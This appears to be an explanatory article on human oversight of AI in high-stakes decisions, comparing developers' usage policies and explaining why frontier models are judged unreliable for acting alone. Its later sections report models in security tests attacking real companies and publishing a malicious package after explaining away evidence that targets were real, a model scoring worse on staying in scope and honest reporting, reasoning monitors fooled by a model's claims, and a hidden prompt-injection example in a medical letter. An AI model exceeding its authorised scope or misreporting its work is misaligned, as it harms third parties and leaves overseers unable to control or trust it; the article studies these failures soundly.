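# Human supervision of AI in high-stakes uses: why developers require it and why governments object

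## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI system?

Human supervision of artificial intelligence (AI), which lawyers and researchers usually call human oversight, means giving a person the job of watching an AI system and the power to change or stop what it does. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects, and describes its main purpose as reducing risk. Researchers studied human supervision in aviation, nuclear power and factories for decades before anyone studied it in AI. The problem has become urgent again because hospitals, banks, welfare agencies and armies now use general-purpose AI in decisions about individuals.

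### Developers, deployers and agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The same model can summarise a contract, write software or extract the findings from a medical report. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets the terms on which others may use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are developers. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, such as a hospital or a benefits agency. People may use a model in the developer's own app or in a deployer's product, which may access the model through a cloud company or a reseller. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its published rules on what its models may be used for, covers all of these routes.

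Supervision depends on both the developer of an AI system and its deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, divides the work between them. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider, roughly the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign this oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". A developer can build a stop button, but the deployer decides how much time the person overseeing the system has for each case.

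It also matters whether the model can act or only answer. A chatbot produces text, which has no effect until somebody uses it. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools, web browsers and connected computer systems. Asked about a benefit claim, a chatbot might draft a refusal letter, while an agent might open the case file, request hospital records, enter the refusal in the payment system and post the letter. For a person to review an agent's work before it takes effect, somebody has to build in a point where the agent stops. Deciding where to put that point is difficult, because a reviewer who sees only the last step may know little about the earlier ones. In *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the law firm Burges Salmon expects agents to make it hard for reviewers to oversee a whole decision process independently.

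### In the loop, on the loop, or absent

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute apply it to any design that builds human oversight, intervention and collaboration into automated decision-making. Anthropic's policy uses it more narrowly, to mean that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When Anthropic's models control potentially dangerous machinery, the company similarly requires that a qualified person be able to observe the equipment and halt it at any time. Use is unsupervised when no person reviews the system's decisions or can stop them in time.

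An office might use a model to assess applications for disability benefit. With a human in the loop, nothing happens to a claimant until an official acts. For one claim, she might have forty minutes to review the application form, the medical records, the model's recommendation to refuse and the passages that led to it. She can grant the benefit, refuse it, change the amount or write to the claimant's doctor for more evidence.

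Suppose the official is now on the loop. The model makes 600 decisions a day, and the computer system holds each letter for 24 hours before sending it. She watches a list on which the software flags odd cases, such as those where income records conflict with the income a claimant declared. She has time to open perhaps 20 files a day, so about 580 claimants receive decisions that no person has read. She can withdraw any letter before the hold ends, and she can halt the whole system if something looks badly wrong.

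In the unsupervised version, the letters go out immediately. The official sees monthly totals of grants and refusals, weeks after the decisions. She can ask for changes to the model, which may help next month's claimants. People the model wrongly refused have to notice the error and manage to lodge an appeal before a human might review their case, and by then the refusal has already taken effect.

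Regulators do not necessarily accept the middle arrangement as human decision-making. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, covers automated decision-making (ADM) with significant effects on people. Under the guidance, a person should review the decision before the organisation applies it, and occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. By that test, the office with an official on the loop would be making 580 solely automated decisions a day.

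Benefits agencies are some way from letting AI decide claims, but they are starting to use it in the work around those decisions. The US Social Security Administration is improving a tool for analysing medical records, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. Its staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

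The volume of claims explains the temptation to go further. The US agency processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025 and still had 830,000 pending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Half an hour of human review for each processed claim would take 1.15 million hours, or more than 600 people working full-time for a year. Three minutes of review per claim would take about 60 people, and would also count on paper as having a human in the loop.

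### Information, competence, time and authority

To catch an AI system's mistakes, the person supervising it needs the relevant information, the competence to judge that information, enough time, and the authority to change the result. A signature shows that someone was present, but any of these can be missing even when the paperwork is in order. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes all four conditions under slightly different names.

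A reviewer lacks the information she needs when she sees the AI system's conclusion but not the basis for it. Suppose the model misreads "cannot stand for more than ten minutes" in a consultant's letter as "can stand for more than ten minutes". If the official's screen shows only "refuse" and a confidence score of 91%, she cannot find the error, however careful she is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that monitoring suffers when warning signs reach the reviewer late or are scattered across several computer systems.

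A competent supervisor understands both the subject and the AI system. An official may know disability law thoroughly but not know what a score of 91% means or which kinds of claim the model handles badly. Courts in the Basque Country have had this problem with a questionnaire-based tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. The tool was designed for the police, and judges later adopted it. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and sometimes followed them without evaluating them critically.

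Lack of time is harder to see from outside, since a hurried approval and a careful one leave the same record. When the ICO looked at how British employers use software that scores job applicants, most employers believed that their managers were making the decisions. But in one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. With many applications to get through, he concentrates on the candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO classes those rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked the button. This is a reason to be wary of surveys in which organisations describe their own checking. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites one in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs and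 only 2% reported no oversight.

Authority means that the reviewer's disagreement changes something. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for cases where a person only seems able to influence the system, for example because the stop button is broken or the organisation routinely ignores objections. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

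These failures tend to occur together. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had the formal right to override the result, so the system officially had a human in the loop. But according to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and the system presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

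Someone with all four may still not make a real effort to supervise, so Sterz and colleagues add that the overseer must want to reduce the risk, which they call having "fitting intentions". The EDPS illustrates this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. In theory, staff had the power and understanding to override a notice, but management set volume targets, and many staff processed notices without proper review. This could also be seen as a shortage of time, but either way the employer caused the problem, and more training for individual reviewers would not have fixed it.

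### Approving each decision or setting the limits

A person can control a system without approving everything it does. They can decide beforehand where it may operate, on which cases, for how long and within what limits, and then let it run. Much of the later argument about military AI concerns whether this is enough.

Under OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships, people can exercise appropriate judgment over some uses of force without making a separate decision about each thing the system does. They must, however, make an informed choice beforehand about what type of target the system may engage, for how long and over what area. The principles are stricter about decisions like those of a benefits office. They rule out automated determinations that a person meets the legal standard for denial of essential services.

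One practical reason for control in advance is that some systems act too fast or too often for anyone to approve each step. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact. They also describe "systemic oversight", in which people study results in bulk and then correct or retrain the system. This can reveal patterns that reviewers of single cases would miss. For example, an analyst with ten thousand refusals could discover that the model refuses people with chronic fatigue twice as often as people with similar limitations from other illnesses. However, that discovery would mainly protect future claimants.

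I think how far a limit set in advance counts as a human decision depends on how much it leaves open. In one of the ICO's examples, a business chooses which payment cards it accepts and a machine rejects the others. The business made that decision, and the machine only applied it. In another, a lettings platform uses a system that weighs a person's rental history, payment behaviour and other signals, and then blocks the lease. That is the system's decision, and the system's designers do not count as having taken part in it. In the benefits office, "refuse anyone under 18" settles the matter in advance, while "refuse anyone whose condition does not prevent them from working" leaves nearly everything to the person or system applying it. An instruction to attack only radar stations inside a marked area for two hours falls somewhere between, because the system still has to recognise a radar station.

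### What makes a use high-stakes

A use is high-stakes when an error can seriously affect someone's life, liberty, health, money or access to essential services. Film recommendations don't meet this definition and don't need an official's approval. Article 7 of the AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission must weigh before adding a use to the law's high-risk list. Most of them concern the severity, reversibility and scale of the harm, and the position of the person affected.

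The severity of an error depends on who bears it as well as on its size. The ICO points out that similar decisions can matter greatly to some people and hardly at all to others, and it advises organisations that cannot reliably tell them apart to apply the safeguards to everyone. Severity also depends on whether the error helps or harms the person. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review decisions on public benefits, but where the law permits, it lets a model grant or continue a benefit without review if the outcome is wholly favourable to the claimant, which excludes a reduced award. This exception makes sense as long as a mistaken grant does not harm the claimant, but it does if the agency later demands the money back.

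It is easy to overestimate how reversible a decision is. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim can pay the arrears six months later, but it cannot give back a flat that the claimant lost in the meantime. Under the AI Act, the Commission may not treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

Faulty software differs from a bad official most in scale. A careless examiner harms the people whose files they handle, but a model with the same fault repeats it in every office that uses it, and each case may look unremarkable on its own.

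The stakes also depend on what the affected person can do about the decision. The AI Act's criteria include whether people can realistically opt out, how much weaker they are than the organisation using the system, and whether existing law offers effective redress. A disability claimant cannot realistically opt out and is in a weak position because there is no other agency to apply to. A right of appeal lowers the stakes somewhat if the claimant knows about it, can understand the reasons for the refusal and is well enough to pursue the case.

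Leading developers require human supervision in high-stakes uses. In 2026 the US government openly clashed with one of them, Anthropic, over the company's limits on military use of its models.

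## Which uses do developers forbid without human review?

Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to let a model decide certain matters about people, such as a loan or job application, unless a person reviews the result. Anthropic's rules are much more detailed than OpenAI's. Both companies revised these rules in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced the current version of its policy on 8 October, and it took effect on 12 November. OpenAI published its revision on 21 October, and it took effect on 20 November.

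### Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas

Anthropic's requirements apply when someone uses Claude to produce what the company calls a "High-risk AI Recommendation" in any of eleven areas. In law, medicine and finance, the rules mostly cover advice to an individual, such as how to answer an eviction notice, whether to raise a dose, or which shares to buy. In the other eight, an organisation decides something about a person: credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication, which includes asylum and citizenship.

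Some of these areas are broader than they sound. Employment covers hiring, dismissal and setting workers' shifts, so a restaurant chain that has Claude write next week's rota needs a qualified person to review it before it is used. Credit includes lowering the limit on a customer's existing card. Education includes grading any exam that determines admission or graduation, unless the exam is multiple choice.

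Criminal justice is missing from the list because Anthropic's general policy bans customers from using Claude to make or even suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release early, even with human review. Anthropic can agree different terms with government customers. The boundary is a little odd because, with a qualified reviewer, Claude may recommend whether someone gets asylum but not whether a prisoner gets parole, although either decision can deprive a person of their liberty.

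### What the reviewer must do

A qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone passes it on as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for its accuracy. To be qualified, they need the training or experience to judge the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one for the work, so a hospital can't have a receptionist approve Claude's treatment plans.

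A supervisor needs competence, authority, information and time. Anthropic spells out the first two, but only the word "meaningfully", which it does not define, covers the others. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases, and it does not say that the reviewer must see the documents behind a recommendation. An insurance adjuster who approves 200 refusals an hour, spending 18 seconds on each, is presumably in breach, but it is hard to say how much time per case would be enough.

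The deployer must also clearly tell the person concerned that AI helped produce the advice or decision. It doesn't have to name Claude, explain what part the model played or say how to contest the result. One sentence at the end of a refusal letter would probably be enough. That could still help a claimant who suspects that her doctor's letter was misread.

The policy exempts much related work from both duties. Claude may explain how a treatment works in general, or help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has already given. It may carry out a decision a person has made, or apply a fixed formula that leaves it no judgment about the individual. It may do internal research, drafting and summarising, as long as the result is not the final recommendation.

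The exclusion for summaries leaves a large gap, because an error in a summary can in practice decide a case even when the model recommends no outcome. Suppose the disability official from the earlier example asks Claude only for a two-page summary of the medical records and then decides the claim herself. Claude has recommended nothing, so Anthropic does not require her to check the summary against the records or to tell the claimant about it. But if the summary has "can stand" where the consultant wrote "cannot stand", she will refuse the claim for the same wrong reason as before. Anthropic could hardly cover every summary, though, without burdening nearly all office work in hospitals and law firms.

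It is also unclear how the requirements apply when a person asks the model for advice directly, with no organisation involved. They cover "anyone" who uses Claude to make a covered recommendation. Read literally, that includes a man who asks the Claude app whether to double his own blood pressure medication, and none of the listed exclusions covers advice for oneself. Few people would find a doctor to review the answer before reading it. The rule makes much more sense for businesses that advise or judge other people.

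### Machines that can hurt people

Anthropic added separate rules in 2026 for hardware that acts on Claude's output without a person approving each action. They cover vehicles and robots moving among people, machinery that could crush or strike someone, dangerous energy or materials, devices that act on the human body, safety systems such as fire suppression, and industrial processes. The last category includes indirect harm, such as food poisoning from a badly controlled production line. Household devices are exempt if they can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience.

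Here the company accepts a qualified human on the loop. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person steps in or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Otherwise a robot arm might keep following its last instruction after the model guiding it went offline.

The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must also enforce any limits on quantities such as speed, force, temperature or dose. Suppose a hospital connects Claude to an infusion pump and writes in its instructions, "never exceed 5 millilitres an hour". Claude may still exceed that limit if it misreads the chart, or if someone hides a malicious instruction in a document it reads (an attack called prompt injection). If the pump's hardware caps the rate at 5 millilitres an hour, the pump stays within the limit whatever the model sends. A nurse watching might need several seconds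 to notice a problem and press stop, and the cap limits the harm in the meantime.

The pump also seems to fall under two conflicting rules. Anthropic lists dose adjustments among medical recommendations, which a qualified person must review beforehand, but it lists devices that adjust a drug among physical actions, which require only an observer with a stop button. It does not say which rule prevails, so a cautious hospital would follow the stricter one.

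### An insurance claim, paid and refused

Where the law allows it, Anthropic waives human review of wholly favourable decisions on insurance claims as well as public benefits. Suppose a pipe bursts and a homeowner claims $8,000 for her kitchen floor and cabinets. Her insurer has Claude read her policy, the photographs and the plumber's invoice, and recommend an outcome.

If Claude recommends paying the full $8,000, the insurer can send the money within minutes without an employee reviewing the file. The waiver covers only human review, so the insurer should still tell the claimant that AI was involved.

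If Claude recommends $5,000 because the cabinets were old, the waiver no longer applies, as with a reduced benefit. A qualified adjuster must review the recommendation before the insurer acts on it, and must be free to restore the missing $3,000. A refusal needs the same review. If Claude concludes that the pipe had leaked for months and that the policy excludes gradual damage, the adjuster must judge whether the photographs show a long-term leak.

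Anthropic's rule is based on who bears the error. The company states that its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals". A rule aimed at accuracy would also require review of full payments, because wrongly paying $8,000 is as large an error as wrongly refusing it. But the insurer, which bears the loss from a wrong payment, chose the model, can track its losses and can switch the system off. The homeowner had no say in the use of the model, and she may be living without a kitchen floor while she appeals a refusal.

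The waiver also gives insurers a reason to approve small claims. If an adjuster costs $60 an hour and a proper review takes half an hour, disputing a $20 item costs $30, which is more than paying it. This is good for honest claimants, but Anthropic leaves insurers with the risk that someone will learn which photographs get the model to approve a claim and collect money without ever dealing with a person. Other customers would pay for those claims through their premiums.

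The waiver applies only to approving insurance claims, public benefits, insurance coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, and access to a healthcare service. Other favorable decisions, such as approving a mortgage or hiring someone, still require human review. Anthropic gives no reason, but plausible ones are that a mortgage can ruin a borrower who should never have been given it, and that hiring one applicant usually means rejecting the others.

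### How Anthropic's requirement changed

The current text is the fifth version of the policy since September 2023, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). The first version to require human review took effect on 6 June 2024. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) said that some decisions made with the help of its products could significantly affect individuals and "require specialized expertise". The rule originally covered seven categories, in which a "qualified professional in that field" had to review the content or decision before it became final. It applied to material for consumers or the general public and to decisions about an individual.

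In 2025, after its business customers had multiplied, Anthropic appeared to narrow its human review requirement. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) stated that the requirements applied when the model's outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". This left some important cases unclear, such as a recruitment firm that uses Claude to rank applicants for an employer. The firm could argue that it needed no reviewer because it gives the ranking to another business and the applicants never see it. But judging by the copy in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, the rule itself still referred to decisions directly affecting individuals, so the applicants' lawyer could argue the opposite.

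The 2026 version settles this by listing candidate ranking and applying the requirements to anyone who uses Claude for it, whoever sees the output. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, reports Anthropic's position that the duties have not changed and that the company has only spelled out when they apply. That is fair for the basic duties of review and disclosure, but a firm that relied on the 2025 announcement now has to find reviewers it thought it didn't need. Cornelißen also points out that a firm's customers, or its own lawyers, can now cite the explicit wording against it.

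Anthropic relaxed other rules. Rijo notes that the list no longer includes automatically generated journalism and other media content, as it did in 2024. A publisher can therefore put out articles written by Claude without an editor reading them, though the policy's bans on disinformation still apply. The reviewer no longer has to be a professional if they have relevant training or experience and the law requires no licence. The waiver for favourable decisions is also new.

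### OpenAI's ban on automated "actions"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas are critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, financial activities and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, safety components of products, migration, national security, intelligence and law enforcement. The list follows the words "such as", so other areas can count too.

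The areas are almost the same as in OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (2025), but the earlier text prohibited only the automation of high-stakes "decisions". OpenAI now refers to actions, including transactions and submissions as well as decisions. The difference matters for agents. Suppose a woman asks an agent to apply for a visa for her, and it submits the form with a wrong date in her travel history. Under the old wording, she could argue that the agent decided nothing, because she chose to apply and a government official will rule on the application. Under the new wording, submitting the form without human review is itself a breach if the consequences for her are serious enough.

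Anthropic treats agents differently. It makes users responsible for whatever their agents do, but its review requirement still depends on whether Claude made a recommendation in a listed area. That requirement might not cover the visa form, unless filling it in counts as preparing a legal document for someone to file. OpenAI also has separate instructions for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates websites. *Using Operator in line with our policies* tells users not to automate stock trades or other investment transactions at all.

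OpenAI's clause is broader than Anthropic's in some respects but requires less of the reviewer. It doesn't specify who must do the review, what they must know, whether they need the power to change the outcome, or whether the review must happen beforehand. The woman with the visa form could presumably review it herself. The clause also doesn't require the deployer to tell anyone that AI was involved.

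OpenAI's policy also has no waiver for favourable decisions. If an insurer uses an OpenAI model to pay the homeowner's $8,000 claim automatically, the action falls in a listed area and clearly affects her finances, so on a plain reading somebody has to review it. The insurer could pay the same claim through Claude without review. OpenAI may not intend to require review here, and it might decide that an ordinary payout is not "high-stakes", but the text gives the insurer little basis for assuming so.

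Under a separate rule for professional advice, a business may not offer a tool that gives other people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Because the rule concerns advice to others, it avoids Anthropic's problem with the man asking about his own medication. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the two developers' 2025 revisions were close to new state laws on AI therapy, such as Illinois's, which requires a licensed professional to deliver the treatment.

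### Google, Microsoft, Meta and DeepSeek

Other large developers have different rules. Those described here date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have revised them since. Google's policy of December 2024 forbade automated decisions with a material detrimental effect on individual rights, in fields such as employment, healthcare, finance, housing and insurance, unless a human supervised them. The word "detrimental" has much the same effect as Anthropic's waiver, but is simpler. The policy would have allowed a system to pay out $8,000 or approve a mortgage without human supervision.

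Microsoft's code of conduct for its business AI services required appropriate human oversight of decisions that could injure someone or have a consequential impact on their legal or financial position, life opportunities or human rights. Defining the covered uses by their consequences avoids the gaps that a list of industries leaves, but each customer has to decide whether its use is consequential enough.

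Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 under an acceptable use policy that did not generally require human review. The policy did prohibit the unlicensed practice of professions such as medicine and law, and unlawful discrimination in employment, credit and housing. A bank that obeyed the law would not have broken Meta's rules by letting Llama refuse loans without human review.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that forbade fully automated decisions adversely affecting a person's legal rights. A month later it released R1, a more capable reasoning model, under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how software is used. Companies could therefore avoid the V3 restriction by using R1.

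### Who checks

Little is public about whether hospitals, banks and insurers follow these rules. Anthropic monitors use of its models and can warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. Rijo points out that since November 2026 it has needed only to suspect a violation before acting, whereas the previous policy referred to learning of one. OpenAI can also withdraw access, and it lets customers appeal.

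Neither company can easily tell when a human reviewer is missing, however. When an insurer sends claims to Claude, the requests may make it obvious that the model is recommending refusals. But Anthropic could receive identical requests whether an adjuster spends half an hour on each file or the insurer's software sends the letters out immediately. To tell the difference, the company would need records from the insurer, an audit or a complaint. Neither usage policy requires deployers to keep records of their reviews. The disclosure duty is slightly easier to check from outside, because the claimant can see whether her letter mentions AI, but she would have to know that AI was involved to notice an omission.

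The enforcement figures that companies publish tend to concern other rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week involved requests that broke the company's election rules. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It also plans a Community Safety Report for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Election misuse and threats of violence are much easier to count than human reviews that never took place, because they appear in the conversation itself.

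Developers lose even this partial view when they release a model with open weights, as Meta and DeepSeek have done. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the model on their own computers, where the developer sees no requests and has no account to suspend. If a lender used a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's V3 to refuse loans automatically, DeepSeek could in principle sue for breach of the licence, but it would first have to find out, probably from a rejected borrower or a former employee. Even then, the lender could switch to DeepSeek's R1 and keep refusing loans automatically.

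## Why do developers say their models are not reliable enough to act alone?

In February 2026, during a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Its reason was partly technical. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called frontier models "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

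The passage claims that frontier models make too many errors, that without proper oversight they cannot match the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails autonomous weapons need "don't exist today". Progress on one of these problems would not necessarily help with the others. A model that misidentifies vehicles half as often as before may still handle a surrendering soldier badly, and better performance at either task would not help a commander stop a weapon that has lost its radio link.

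Amodei leaves open the future use of fully autonomous weapons, which he concedes "may prove critical for our national defense", and he calls the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital. He also says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept. According to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote the same evening that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but did want to use the model for all lawful purposes.

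### Confident guesses

An AI system that makes mistakes can still be fairly safe if it flags the cases it is unsure about, because software can then send those cases to a person. The official who opens 20 of 600 benefit files a day depends on this. If the model reports as much confidence in its wrong refusals as in its right ones, few of its errors will be among the 20 files she opens.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Models could answer or decline each of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis, the testing firm where the researchers work, uses the test to calculate a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10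 wrong and declines 10 has a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. It scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. Together, these figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, so even the model with the best net score usually guesses when it doesn't know.

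A low rate alone does not make a model safe, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. The test also covers only recall, whereas a hospital or benefits agency would normally give the model the relevant records. But those records are often incomplete, and a model that guesses when it cannot recall a fact may also guess when the records omit one.

### Models that exceed their instructions

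In July 2026 Anthropic found that its own models had broken into other organisations' computers. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration mistake.

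Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company with the same name as a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had first written that doing this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A third, unreleased model broke into a company's application, realized that the target was real, and stopped.

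Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, it instead blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked, and it gave up the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also restarted the model that had originally stopped, and it continued attacking on most attempts, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

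The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products, and they had instructions to attack a computer. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. That should reassure a law firm more than an army, because an autonomous weapon is also told to attack, and the difficult part is attacking only the right target. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because it had the right name, and a weapon could similarly attack the wrong convoy because it was the right size and on the right road.

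This can happen without a configuration mistake. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that its agents took sustained action against real people, and describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

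In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Yet people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Worse reporting is a particular problem for supervisors, who often have little to go on except the agent's own account of its work.

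### Situations nobody tested

OpenAI's tests worked in this case, but Anthropic's gave no warning of the break-ins. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved this way roughly 30% of the time, although the company is unsure how well the results apply outside tests. It calls designing tests that represent real use "an open research problem".

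This is some evidence for Amodei's point about judgment. A good soldier who finds that her orders no longer fit the situation will stop and ask for new ones. Mythos 5, by contrast, started with a false statement about its situation, found plenty of evidence against it, and explained that evidence away.

People can also mislead a model on purpose. Language models receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, and they do not always keep the two apart, which makes prompt injection possible. A claimant could add "this applicant meets all the criteria" to a medical letter in white type on a white background. An official reading the printed letter would not see the sentence, but it would be in the text the model receives. In war, armies routinely use decoys and false radio traffic, and an enemy who learned which signals a model relies on would start producing them.

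### Missing safeguards

If a model may fail, something outside it has to limit the damage. A simple controller can enforce a hard cap like the one on the infusion pump, because it only has to check a number. Engineers could similarly confine a weapon to an area on a map or make it shut down after two hours. But a simple controller could not enforce a rule against attacking civilians, because it would have to recognise them, and that is the task the model might get wrong.

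Developers therefore also use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to watch what an agent does. When Anthropic tested several kinds on its incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated.

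Many monitoring techniques are new, and researchers do not understand their limits well, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). The institute also reports that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Amodei does not specify which guardrails he means, so it is hard to tell how far away they are.

### How small error rates add up

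An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, so even a small chance of error at each step can make it unreliable. If each step has a 99% chance of success, and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
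| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real agents depart from this formula because they can correct their own errors. An agent that writes a faulty program, sees it crash and fixes it loses only a little time. If an agent catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This only works for errors it can undo. It can't recall a missile, or a refusal letter that a claimant has read, so it makes sense to require human approval just before an irreversible step.

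Errors are also correlated, which makes failures rarer but much larger for a given average error rate. Mythos 5 made an early mistake about where it was, and many of its later decisions depended on that mistake. All four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same wrong company.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will attack the wrong target in each launch, and a commander can anticipate this. If all the drones run the same model and respond to the same misleading signal, the average is still ten per launch, but 99 launches out of 100 might go perfectly while all 1,000 drones attack the wrong target in the other.

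Correlated errors also weaken the usual remedy of asking several systems and taking the majority answer. Three independent systems that are each wrong 1% of the time produce a wrong majority in about 0.03% of cases. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 1% of cases, as often as a single copy.

### Simulated crises and targeting

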